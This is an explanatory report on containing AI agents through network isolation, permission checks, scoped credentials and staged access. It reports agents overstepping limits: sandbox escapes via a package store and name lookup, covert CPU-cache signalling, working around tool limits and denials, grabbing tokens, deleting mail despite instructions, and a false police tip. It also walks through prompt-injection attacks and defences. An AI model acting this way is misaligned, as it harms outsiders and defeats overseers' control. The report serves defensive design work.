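The false homicide tip that an AI model submitted went to spam and never reached investigators. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, ended the testing process that produced it, and added a check for future tests. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, more than eleven weeks after the tip was submitted. The police department called the delay unacceptable.

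No plausible threshold for hacking ability would have stopped Haiku from submitting the false tip, because filling in a form takes almost no hacking ability. The presumption rule wouldn't have helped for long either, since a small model could be tested, found unable to hack, and allowed online. The failure was in the permissions. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Anthropic had told Haiku never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. Fail-safe defaults are meant to expose this kind of gap. If Haiku had needed express permission to submit anything, someone would have had to decide whether to let it practise on a police tip line.

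### Other ways to choose

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, avoids the timing problem because a developer can estimate it before training begins. Some laws use it to define which models they cover. But efficient training can make a model more capable than one would expect from its compute. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not depend on the legal compute thresholds, although OpenAI's governance framework does.

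A developer could instead restrict every model close in capability to its best one. This also requires no finished test, and it covers new flagships automatically. However, the threshold rises when a stronger model arrives, so last year's best model may no longer be covered even though it is as capable as before. A fixed comparison, such as OpenAI's with Sol, avoids this. The rule might also restrict a weaker developer's best model unnecessarily.

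The type of task is easy to check, and both companies have used it to decide which agents to restrict. Anthropic applies its strictest testing practices to cyber evaluations of models with reduced safeguards, partly because these tests reward persistence in getting around obstacles. But agents can also behave dangerously during tasks that seem harmless. OpenAI's agents first left files in the package store during a spreadsheet task. In October, Anthropic decided to extend its offline rule to all internal evaluations, which is good evidence that covering only some types of task missed too much.

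The last option is to decide which agents are covered by the harm the access itself could do. An agent that can submit forms or use someone's account can affect outsiders even if its abilities are limited. The table compares these triggers in four cases.

| | **Access appears narrow** | **Access reaches real outside systems** |
|---|---|---|
| **Less capable model** | A small model draws a chart offline. Every trigger leaves it alone, at little risk. | Haiku 4.5 sends a false tip to the police. Triggers based on capability, closeness to the best model and cyber tasks miss it, and one based on compute probably does too. |
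| **Highly capable model** | OpenAI's agents reach Hugging Face through a package store. A trigger based on access misses this if it counts only direct internet connections. So does a capability threshold set at Critical. | Claude Mythos Preview runs commands on a university's server. A trigger limited to cyber tasks misses it. |

The two cases on the diagonal from Haiku to Hugging Face show why thresholds should use both capability and access. A highly capable agent can turn a narrow permission into a wide one, so its developer has to judge access to the package store by what that agent could do with it. A less capable agent is unlikely to do this, but it can misuse a wide permission without special skill.

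Every new agent should start without permission to change anything outside its sandbox. The agent's capability should determine how strong the sandbox must be and how much evidence the developer needs before opening it. Blocking form submissions might be enough for Haiku on a page it only has to read. For a model like Astra, even letting it read live pages is a serious decision, because it requires a connection to the servers that host them.

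## Cutting off the network

A rule that a model like Astra may not open live web pages is harder to enforce than to make, because a request for a page passes through several systems on its way out of a data centre, and each has only some of the information needed to refuse the right requests. OpenAI said in November that it had restructured its research systems after the July breach. It now combines sandboxes that restrict what a model may do, virtual machines that separate the model's work from the underlying computer, and network and cloud perimeters that cut the entire cluster (a large group of linked computers) off from the internet.

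### One request through four layers

Suppose the agent with the missing charting library bypasses the package store and requests the library from a public website. The request first goes through the sandbox. Many sandboxes are containers, which are ordinary programs that the operating system restricts. According to The Stack, a technology news site, Linux can hide other programs, files and networks from the code in a container, cap its processor time and memory, and block selected system calls. A system call is a program's request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to do something like open a file or a connection. If the container has no access to an outside network, the agent's request fails at the sandbox.

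A container allows any call that its rules permit, whatever the program's reason for making it. All the containers on a computer also share its kernel, so a flaw in the kernel could let code break out of any of them. Google's open-source tool gVisor reduces this risk by intercepting many system calls before they reach the kernel, but an attacker could break into gVisor first and attack the kernel from there.

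OpenAI therefore used microVMs, stripped-down virtual machines that give every sandbox its own kernel. Code that escapes from the container and takes over this kernel is still inside a simulated computer, and the hardware of the real computer, the host, helps keep it there. The host can refuse the agent's connection whatever has happened inside the virtual machine. But it generally handles only outgoing traffic, so it may not be able to identify which program sent a request or detect whether an attacker controls the kernel. Virtual machines on the same host also share its processor, which gives agents a possible way to signal each other.

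If the request gets past the host, it reaches the cluster's internal network, where controls typically check its sender, destination and connection type. The public website is not on the list of approved destinations, so the network drops the request. It would have accepted a request to the package store, which is on the list, but it has no information about what the store will do next.

The final check is at the cloud perimeter, the outer edge of the developer's rented or owned computers. Only a few internal systems may contact outside addresses, and an agent's sandbox is not one of them. But when the package store fetches a library for the agent, the request comes from the store, so the perimeter checks the store's permissions. The request may not show that an agent prompted it.

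The layers are therefore much better at stopping direct requests than indirect ones. In the July breach, the outbound controls blocked the agent's direct attempt, but the agent then got out through the store.

### The services that stay connected

A developer can remove the package store, as OpenAI did in the environment where the breach began, but can't remove every connection. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI cut the number of connections its models might use to reach the internet but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication.

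Metrics are measurements, such as speed and error rates, that researchers use to judge whether a training run is working. Logs record what the agents did, and monitoring depends on them. Metrics and logs both carry data out of the sandbox, including text or numbers that an agent produced. Authentication, which checks who is making a request, may rely on an outside login provider and handles the credentials that open other systems. Agents also need name lookup, which turns a web address into the numerical address that computers use. A lookup server that doesn't recognise a name usually forwards the request to a server elsewhere, so the request itself can carry a message out.

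OpenAI had its own agents attack the remaining services, and the agents found vulnerabilities in "almost every one" that gave them limited forms of internet access. OpenAI says it has since installed patches, tightened the network restrictions and reported the vulnerabilities to the vendors.

*サンドボックスの閉鎖性は、AIエージェントが到達できる範囲で決まる*, a Japanese-language post by the software-tools company GitLab, explains why lists of approved connections miss this problem. An engineer drawing up such a list usually asks what data could leave through each destination. With a capable agent, the engineer also needs to ask what each destination can reach, because an agent that takes over the package store gains the store's internet connection.

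GitLab recommends restricting the store to the outside libraries it distributes, blocking functions that ordinary downloads never use, and setting alerts for unusual traffic. It also recommends treating every internal service that untrusted code can contact as if it were on the public internet. That last rule is demanding because companies often protect internal services less carefully, assuming only their own staff will use them.

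Repairing a service is also less reliable than removing it. After the repairs of early July, agents got out through a separate, previously unknown flaw in the package store, according to OpenAI's technical report on the breach. GitLab adds that the store's code was not public and had not been in the agents' training data, so secrecy did not protect the store either.

A service with no internet connection can still be a weak point if it reads what agents send. In SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can't override*, security researchers describe seven cases in which restricted coding agents got past their sandboxes through trusted software outside. They argue that the boundary has to cover every system that can receive, trust or act on an agent's output. For example, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a common data-compression tool, that could let malicious data cause affected software to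 run an attacker's code, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*. If a logging service used a vulnerable version to unpack an agent's files, the agent might be able to take over the service by sending it a malicious file.

OpenAI's August rules partly cover this. They require stronger sandboxes for the model's own code and for software that an attacker could compromise while it processes the model's output. OpenAI also designed its network controls so that one compromised task or service should not be enough to open access to the internet or another internal network. That is a sensible standard for a shared service because it allows for the service sometimes failing.

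Keeping to the standard is difficult because the systems keep changing. The Greek technology site InfoCom (2026) describes a September post on X by an anonymous OpenAI security engineer, who said that training needs many different resources and tools and that thousands of researchers build, modify and test the environments. The engineer complained that almost every post drew five to ten replies telling OpenAI to just disconnect the models. The complaint is partly fair, because such frequent changes make a list of approved connections go out of date. But a research group that adds a connection every week has a greater need for a rule that blocks new ones until somebody has examined them.

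### The offline web

OpenAI announced on 23 October that it trains frontier models with no live internet access, but the practice was not new. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces a company statement that describes the 20 September incident as a model finding a way outside its "offline world". The offline web was therefore already in use when a mistake in the name-lookup settings let the model past it.

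OpenAI uses simulated internet environments as well as saved pages, according to The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access*. Simulated sites can respond when an agent submits a form or changes a setting, though they are less realistic than the live web.

The collection of saved pages has to be complete before the agents start using it. If it fetched missing pages from the live web on request, it would have the same weakness as the package store. Even a complete collection is a shared service if many sandboxes can query it. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's September guidelines for reinforcement learning call for attacks on every service a model could reach during training, and give the internet cache as an example. In OpenAI's tests, agents signaled to each other through a component of the offline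 web.

The policy leaves some room for live access. According to Engadget, OpenAI says the live internet isn't necessary for training or for "most evaluation", which implies that some evaluations may still need it. They might need it to measure what a model could do for a real attacker. The UK AI Security Institute turned on live internet access for a hacking exercise that began on 25 July so that agents could download tools and work in conditions closer to a human attacker's. OpenAI says the institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond the permitted scope, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the instructions had named several systems as off limits.

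OpenAI's stated requirement is narrower than a complete ban. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache* quotes the company as saying it must always be able to prevent "unauthorized, arbitrary access to the live internet". This wording doesn't cover access that OpenAI has approved, and it arguably doesn't cover an agent sending a few characters out through a lookup server, which is unauthorised but hardly arbitrary. A regulator copying the rule would be wise to drop "arbitrary", because the model in the September incident had only limited access and used it to question an outside chatbot.

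OpenAI has not described the safeguards that would justify wider access, but its stated reasons for the policy suggest three areas that would need to improve: alignment research, monitoring, and the security of internet infrastructure. OpenAI can work on the first two itself. The third depends on thousands of other organisations repairing their systems, and they may do so more slowly than models improve at breaking in. If wider access must wait for those repairs, the policy could stay in place for a very long time.

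An individual model may not have to wait for any of this, because OpenAI's staff can connect it to the wider internet once it passes a safety review and enters internal deployment. The offline rule covers only part of a model's life, so how much it protects outsiders depends on what OpenAI learns before that part ends.

### OpenAI's agents attack its own defences

After the September incident, OpenAI red-teamed its network isolation, attacking its own defences to find weaknesses. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* gives the fullest account. The attackers were teams of agents running on some of OpenAI's most capable models, including the then unreleased GPT-6 Astra Cyber and an internal frontier model. Their objectives were to reach the live internet, cross an internal security boundary, and communicate with agents in other sandboxes.

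OpenAI ran the tests on isolated copies of its research infrastructure and used hundreds of billions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. It helped the attackers by giving them source code, configuration details and documents describing possible vulnerabilities. In some tests it assumed that the inner defences had already failed, so an agent began outside its sandbox, past the monitors and in full control of the host, and tried to reach the internet. This tests the outer layers well, because a strong sandbox would otherwise hide any weakness behind it.

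The agents found previously unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* says some agents combined several flaws to escape from virtual machines, and some moved between systems or reached the internet through internal services that still had a limited outside connection. TechCentral.ie reports that OpenAI contributed fixes to open-source projects, including the Linux kernel and gVisor.

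Agents on separate virtual machines with no network link between them also exchanged test secrets by affecting and timing hardware that the machines shared. Researchers had demonstrated such a channel between two Amazon virtual machines in 2017. In most of OpenAI's tests, the company pointed the agents to the channel or told them how to use it, and most of the channels were slow and hard to exploit. The result shows what the models can do when asked, but is weak evidence that they would do it in ordinary training. A network perimeter doesn't protect against this kind of communication, because nothing crosses the perimeter. OpenAI has added monitoring checks for agents that try to cooperate this way.

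OpenAI's main conclusion was that its agents found "no route to the internet they could easily exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. The agents did find routes, since almost every remaining service gave them some internet access, but OpenAI claims each was either difficult to use or visible to its monitors. Containment therefore still depends partly on the monitors working and on somebody stopping the agent in time. TechCentral.ie reports a broader claim, that OpenAI's monitoring currently catches every attempt to bypass security.

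Outside evidence gives reason to doubt the broader claim. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to The Straits Times. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The review shows that an outside team could find a gap in OpenAI's monitoring, but because it came before the October announcement, it doesn't show that the present monitors have the same gap.

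OpenAI designed the red-teaming, chose the attackers and reported the results itself, but public records support part of its account. Brotli's maintainers released corrected versions, and the developers of Node.js, a widely used system for running web software, credited OpenAI's researchers with reporting the flaw. These records are good evidence that the agents can find serious weaknesses, but they don't show how many the agents missed.

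Diario TI also reports that the agents found fewer vulnerabilities as the campaign went on. This could mean that few were left, or that these models couldn't find the rest. OpenAI expects future models to find flaws that nobody knows about today, so it has set aside computing power to continue the attacks and made the results part of its safety cases. In its September guidelines, it recommends attacking with checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved partway through training. This helps because the model in training may become a better attacker than the finished models that tested its sandbox.

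### When two barriers fail together

Under OpenAI's August standard, a single compromise should not be enough to open access to the internet. This relies on a second barrier working when the first has failed, and the second barrier adds less protection if the same event can defeat both.

Suppose that each of two barriers fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, an attempt gets past both with a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or once in 10,000 attempts. Now suppose that 5% of each barrier's failures come from a cause that also defeats the other, such as a mistaken setting that both use. If *p* is the probability that one barrier fails and *β* is the share of failures with a common cause, the probability that both fail is

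*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

The first part covers the common cause and the second covers two separate failures that coincide. With *p* = 0.01 and *β* = 0.05, the first part is 0.0005 and the second is about 0.00009. The total is 0.00059, or about one in 1,700 attempts. The common cause accounts for only 5% of each barrier's failures but about 85% of the cases in which both fail.

The table shows what happens when the developer improves the barriers or adds another, assuming that the common cause defeats all of them.

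| | **All failures independent** | **5% of failures share a cause** |
|---|---|---|
| **Two barriers, each failing once in 100 attempts** | once in 10,000 | about once in 1,700 |
| **Two barriers, each failing once in 1,000 attempts** | once in 1,000,000 | about once in 20,000 |
| **Three barriers, each failing once in 100 attempts** | once in 1,000,000 | about once in 2,000 |

Adding a third barrier barely helps if it shares the weakness of the first two. Reducing the share of failures that have a common cause from 5% to 1% would help more, because the original two barriers would then fail together about once in 5,000 attempts.

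In the September incident, OpenAI's sandbox could use a lookup server that forwarded queries to the outside, so a single wrong setting was enough to open a way out. According to Diario TI, OpenAI responded by adding blocks at two independent layers and limiting lookups to approved domains and record types. If someone misconfigures the lookup server again, the other layer should still block the traffic.

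OpenAI has not published the details that would show whether the blocks are independent. If both take their approved domains from the same file, one bad entry opens both. If the same engineer changes both in one update, a misunderstanding could also open both. A developer can reduce these risks by using different software and staff for each block, and can check for them by turning off one block at a time to see whether the other still works. OpenAI ran a version of this check in its tests that began with an agent in control of the host.

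The percentages in the example are invented. At those rates, 10,000 attempts would produce about one escape if the barriers were independent and about six if they shared 5% of their failures. But real attempts would not be independent of one another. The agents in July shared what they learned, and once one agent has found a way through both barriers, the next can use it almost every time until somebody closes it. The calculation is therefore more useful for comparing designs than for predicting how often agents will escape.

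### The case for pulling the cable

In both of OpenAI's 2026 escapes, the agents used a physical connection that software was supposed to keep closed. An air gap would have left them no path to the internet, even with the same flawed package store and misconfigured lookup server.

After the July breach, Rafe Pilling, a threat-intelligence director at the security company Sophos, said in IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox* that the right environment for such a test was "completely air-gapped away from the internet". Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, also called for air-gapped networks, according to the design company ZURB. She doesn't expect companies to spend the money "until they're forced to".

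According to InfoCom, Steven Adler objected to moving researchers into the data centres partly because of the burden on a company that did this alone. Researchers normally start, inspect and repair training runs from their desks, and air-gapping would end that. A fault at night would have to wait for somebody on site, and the people who watch the monitors would have to be there too.

Part of this objection would disappear if every developer had to do the same, because no company would fall behind its competitors by acting alone. The staffing problem would remain, but it is much smaller if the air gap covers only the most dangerous work. Pilling was talking about a test of hacking ability with the usual safeguards removed, whereas Adler was talking about AI data centres in general. Developers can install the software for a test on the machines beforehand, and a small team could stay on site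 while the test runs.

Even this would be expensive. The July evaluation involved tens of thousands of agents, which would need many specialised processors that might stand idle between tests. The developer would also have to bring a copy of its most capable model to the site and protect it from theft. An air gap also can't stop agents inside the facility from signalling through shared hardware, and it provides no check on what people carry in and out on storage drives.

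Data diodes, devices whose hardware lets data travel in only one direction, could replace some of the remaining connections. Logs and metrics, which need no reply, could leave through one, and software packages could enter through another after an inspection. Authentication needs an exchange of messages, so it would have to run entirely inside. Agents wouldn't need to look up outside names because they would have no live sites to contact. An agent could still put harmful data into an outgoing log, but it couldn't receive a reply or fetch anything from the web. Staff could no longer control a run from elsewhere, which brings back some of Adler's objection.

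A full air gap is hard to justify for ordinary training while developers still have unnecessary services to remove and shared causes of failure to fix. It is much easier to justify for tests that ask a highly capable model to attack computer systems with its safeguards off. These tests run for a limited time, and a failure can put an expert attacker on other people's networks. Developers already use their strictest isolation for these tests, and they should try physical separation here first.

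## Restricting tools and credentials, and approving single actions

Most agents will keep some connections and tools, and network controls can't check everything an agent does with them. They may detect a connection to the team's code repository but lack the information to distinguish adding a file from deleting one. A permission check works closer to the agent and examines each tool call before it runs.

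### Allow, deny or ask

The agent first requests a tool call, such as installing a package. Software outside the model reads the tool's name, its target (a file, website or account) and its arguments, which specify what the tool should do. It compares these with a written policy and returns one of three answers. "Allow" runs the tool. "Deny" sends the agent an error, ideally with a reason, so that it can try something permitted or stop. "Ask" holds the call until a person or an automated reviewer decides.

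The check has to be outside the model because the model can ignore an instruction. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to.

Here is a short policy for the agent that draws a chart from a spreadsheet. It denies any call that matches no rule, and if two rules match, the stricter one applies.

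| Tool | Target and arguments | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file | Anything in the project folder | Allow |
| Write a file | Anything in the project folder | Allow |
| Write a file | The file that holds this policy | Deny |
| Run a script | Inside the sandbox, with no network connection | Allow |
| Install a package | On the project's approved list | Allow |
| Install a package | Anything else in the package store | Ask |
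| Send code | A new branch of the team's repository | Ask |

The agent first requests the charting library, and the check allows the installation because the library is on the approved list. Once the chart is ready, the agent requests permission to send its script to a new branch, a separate copy of the code that colleagues can inspect before adopting it. The check returns "ask", so a colleague reviews the script and its destination before approving the request.

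The agent then asks to put the spreadsheet on a public file-sharing site so that the colleague can open it. No rule covers this, so the check denies it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar real case. After a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but an automated check stopped it.

The rule about scripts depends on the sandbox, because without the sandbox a script could do things that the rest of the policy forbids. Many people write such a rule for convenience. In June 2026, nearly half the active command-line users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had written a standing rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything.

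### Ranking permissions by possible harm

Whoever writes a policy has to decide how it answers each call. The table ranks six kinds of permission from least to most dangerous, with a starting rule for a new agent.

| Permission | Possible harm | Starting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | The agent obtains private data or credentials, which it may later use or send | Allow for chosen files |
| Writing inside the sandbox | The agent spoils its own work, and staff can discard the sandbox | Allow |
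| Writing outside the sandbox | The agent deletes or corrupts other people's files and services | Deny |
| Spending | Someone loses money, up to any limit on the account | Deny |
| Publishing | Private data or false claims reach people, and nobody can recall them | Deny |
| Changing permissions | The agent gains any of the powers above | Deny, even after wider access |

The order depends mainly on whether the harm can be reversed and who suffers it. Spending ranks below publishing because a bank can cap an account, but nobody can limit how far a leaked file spreads. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a broadly similar approach. Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit the current project without review, because users can inspect the edits afterwards. Its default rules block actions such as mass deletion of cloud storage, sending internal data outside, disabling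 logs, and changing the agent's own permissions.

Reading is the hardest action to classify because its risk depends on what else the agent can do. Reading a spreadsheet of salaries does no harm inside an offline sandbox, but an agent that has read it can do much more damage if it is later allowed to publish. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes showing approvers how a request connects to the agent's earlier actions. A simpler precaution is to deny all publishing for the rest of a session once the agent has read private data.

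### Credentials that expire

Credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, need their own limits because a permission check covers only the calls that pass through it. A credential works for whoever holds it, so an agent with network access could use one from inside a script without going through the check again.

Standing privileges are permissions that stay valid whether or not a task needs them, such as those of a borrowed employee account. Anthropic describes one agent that hit a login error and began searching settings files for other tokens, and another that uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. Neither agent had hostile instructions, and Anthropic regards such cases as overeager attempts to help.

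Standing privileges also make an agent useful to an attacker. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports an internal exercise in February 2026, in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude harmful instructions. In 24 of 25 attempts, Claude sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Defences that compare an action with the user's wishes couldn't detect the attack, because the instructions came from the user. Keeping the credentials where Claude couldn't read them would have prevented the theft.

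Keeping the lasting credential outside the sandbox is safer. When a task begins, a separate service issues a temporary token with only the permissions the task needs. The charting agent might get a one-hour token that only lets it add branches to one repository. Someone who stole the token couldn't delete the main branch, and the token would soon stop working. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, uses a restricted token for each session, and revoking it leaves the user's own login intact. For cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic says partners should keep even the keys to the model's API outside the test environment.

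When agents work quickly, limiting what a credential can access matters more than making it expire early, because an hour is long enough to copy a repository. The agent also must not choose the scope of its own access. When someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, it chose a role with full administrative control, and an automated check caught the mismatch.

A developer can't narrow the credentials that other organisations expose. Claude Mythos 5 obtained paid data with tokens that public websites give to visitors, and only limits on its web access could have prevented that.

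### Allowed tools, forbidden purposes

An agent can also use a permitted tool in a way its developer meant to prevent. Anthropic puts length limits on some of its page-fetching tools to block unwanted actions. Several models, including Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5, found ways around those limits, according to Search Engine Journal. The models had permission to fetch pages, so a check of the tool's name alone would have allowed every call.

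Anthropic describes most of the behaviour in its October report as persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't finish a task. ANI reports that the company is fixing or removing training environments that reward this. Until that works, an agent may respond to a denial by looking for another route. Claude Code instructs the agent not to work around a denial, and brings in a person after three denials in a row or twenty in a session.

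A list of approved websites can fail in the same way. Claude Cowork had permission to contact Anthropic's servers, which it needs to function. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude upload a user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The destination was on the list, so the network control allowed the upload. Anthropic now treats each entry on such a list as a "capability grant", because the entry permits everything the agent can do at that address. The repaired control also checks which account a request belongs to.

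NVIDIA's OpenShell, a sandbox for agents, offers more detailed rules. According to NVIDIA's *What is the best way to enforce least-privilege network access* (2026), it blocks every outgoing connection unless a rule names both the destination and the program making the request. A rule could therefore let only the charting agent's package installer contact the package store. For some services, a rule can also permit reading but block changes. NVIDIA gives no test results to support these claims about its own product.

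Such rules would limit what an agent can do, but they can't show why it is doing it. An agent can send out private data by including it in the address of a page it asks to read, and it can use the package installer to fetch a harmful package. If a developer can't describe the permitted use of a tool precisely enough for software to check, it is safer not to give a new agent that tool.

### Testing policies outside the model

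Most research on permission checks concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. Researchers often use AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. It records whether the agent completes the user's task and whether the attack succeeds.

CaMeL, a 2025 system by Debenedetti and colleagues, uses one model to write a plan from the user's request and another to read untrusted files and messages. The system stores the contents of those files and messages in variables the planner cannot read, and the second model processes them in isolation. If the user asks the agent to send Bob the date mentioned in a document, the second model can extract the date, but an instruction in the document to email someone else never reaches the planner.

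The weakness is that the plan can't depend on what the agent discovers. For example, an agent asked to carry out the to-do list in an email can't plan the work without reading the list. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that defences of this general kind had reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%.

Progent lets the plan change and controls the permissions instead. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, check each call against rules about the tool and its arguments, and deny any call that no rule permits. A language model drafts the policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the old policy with the new one. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* permits, a new policy *P′* takes effect automatically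 only if

*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Permissions can therefore shrink automatically but grow only with approval. Suppose the to-do list in the email includes summarizing recent messages and posting the summary on Slack. The first policy permits only a search for that email. Permission to read other messages and post on Slack needs approval. Once the agent learns the user's Slack name, the policy automatically narrows to allow only posts addressed to that user. If one of the messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, any attempt by the agent to follow it fails because no rule permits sending email. The attack might lead the language model to propose such a rule, but an approver could still refuse it.

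On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. Task success fell from 79.4% to 76.3% without an attack and rose from 54.0% to 61.3% during attacks, according to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026). On the ASB benchmark, Progent cut the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, every proposed expansion of the policy was approved automatically, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of policy changes were expansions, so the reviewer had few decisions to make.

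In 2026, Kolluri and colleagues built a stronger system, Prudentia, which labels data to show whether it is trusted and who may read it. The agent has access to the policy and can take it into account when planning. It can also ask the user to vouch for a whole email, so if the email lists ten tasks, one decision replaces ten approvals. That decision is harder, though, because the user has to notice any harmful instruction among the ten. Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer human interventions than FIDES, the system it builds on.

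Kolluri and colleagues also argue that earlier comparisons exaggerated how much strict policies reduce task completion. They measure the share of tasks that an agent completes with at most *k* human interventions. Earlier studies tested protected agents with *k* = 0, so any call that broke the policy failed, but compared them with unprotected agents that faced no such limit. Part of the apparent drop in completed tasks occurred because no person could approve a legitimate exception.

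*NOMOS* (2026) turns an organisation's written rules into permission checks. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, attacks succeeded against two unprotected models 46.5% and 44.1% of the time. With the checks in place, no harmful call that the benchmark counts as a successful attack got through. Some attacks still redirected payments to payees the user already knew, but the benchmark didn't count these. In a travel task, the checks allowed an agent to email the user's passport and card numbers to an address from the user's own request, because the written policy didn't forbid it.

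These results should be read with caution when the agent itself may be the problem. CaMeL and Prudentia assume that the planning model is trustworthy, whereas a default-off policy treats a new model as untrusted. *Bounded Agents* (2026) comes closer to that situation. It inserted harmful calls directly, as if an attacker had taken full control of the model, and 18 of 609 attacks (about 3%) succeeded. However, those calls were fixed, and a capable agent could study each denial and try something else.

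Newer models may also gain less from these systems on ordinary injection attacks. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), two models released that year resisted every attack in a small set of banking tests, even without outside protection. A strict list of known payees reduced their success on legitimate tasks from 100% to 80%, because it blocked a first payment to someone new. An "ask" rule might have let that payment through, if a person had examined the request properly.

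### When the check asks a person

Approvers often have little to examine. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. Someone who approves a command to run a setup script may not know what the script will do. OpenShell's prompt shows the destination, port and program, according to NVIDIA's *What's the best way to require human approval* (2026). That helps with an unfamiliar destination, but it doesn't show what the agent would send. The approval also lasts until someone destroys and recreates the sandbox, so it may cover many later requests.

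Anthropic reports that users accept 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from about 93% in its earlier figures. Most of the requests were probably safe, so this alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is stronger evidence. Each tester did a coding task during which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

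The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. But people take similar shortcuts in ordinary work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had chosen to approve actions automatically.

Asking users to write rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. Yan gave 113 people without software backgrounds a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants approved each action, some relied on automated review, and others wrote rules for spending, publishing, deleting and reading private data. The rule-writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They faced fewer prompts, but blocked 20 percentage points less of the unwanted behaviour than people who approved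 each action. Participants approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead under their rules.

The people who approved each action in Yan's study blocked roughly 60% of the unwanted actions, far more than Anthropic's testers did. But they saw only 18 requests, and more than a third were unwanted. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones, which is closer to real work. An "ask" rule is therefore weakest where bad requests are rare.

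The best remedy is to ask for approval less often. When Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox that confined file changes to the workspace and denied network access by default, permission prompts fell by 84%. Many prompts became unnecessary because the sandbox limited the harm the agent could do without approval. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) adds that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones concern the dangerous actions.

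### Automated review

Automated review avoids reviewer fatigue. Claude Code's auto mode sends most actions outside the project to a second model, which receives the user's messages and the requested tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%.

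Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, designed this comparison, and obviously dangerous commands are an easy test. An earlier version of auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped, while blocking 0.4% of harmless ones. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. In later tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, auto mode missed 7% of deliberately difficult attacks, down from 12% before Anthropic improved it.

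How well automated review works also depends on the model doing it. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), one small reviewer cut successful attacks only from 45 to 30 in 949 attempts. A stronger reviewer may share weaknesses with the agent if both come from the same developer. A shared weakness could make both fail at once, just as a common cause can defeat two network barriers together.

For routine actions, the evidence favours automated review over repeatedly asking people for approval. It doesn't show that automated review beats a careful expert, and Anthropic still advises people to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Human attention is also more useful for larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests.

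Some actions shouldn't reach either reviewer. Auto mode's reviewer is designed never to approve sending private code or passwords outside, so a user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. For a new agent, the same rule should cover publishing and changing permissions. During training, nobody is available to answer prompts, so every "ask" has to be decided automatically or denied.

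## Granting access in stages

A policy that denies most of a new agent's requests needs a way to grant more of them later, or the agent will never be much use. Developers have some experience with widening access gradually, though it comes from releasing models to the public. In 2019, OpenAI published GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, as a series of models, and looked for misuse after each release. OpenAI (2024) says it found no significant misuse and then published the full model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It offered GPT-3 only through its own servers, partly because it could still restrict that access later, which is impossible once weights are published.

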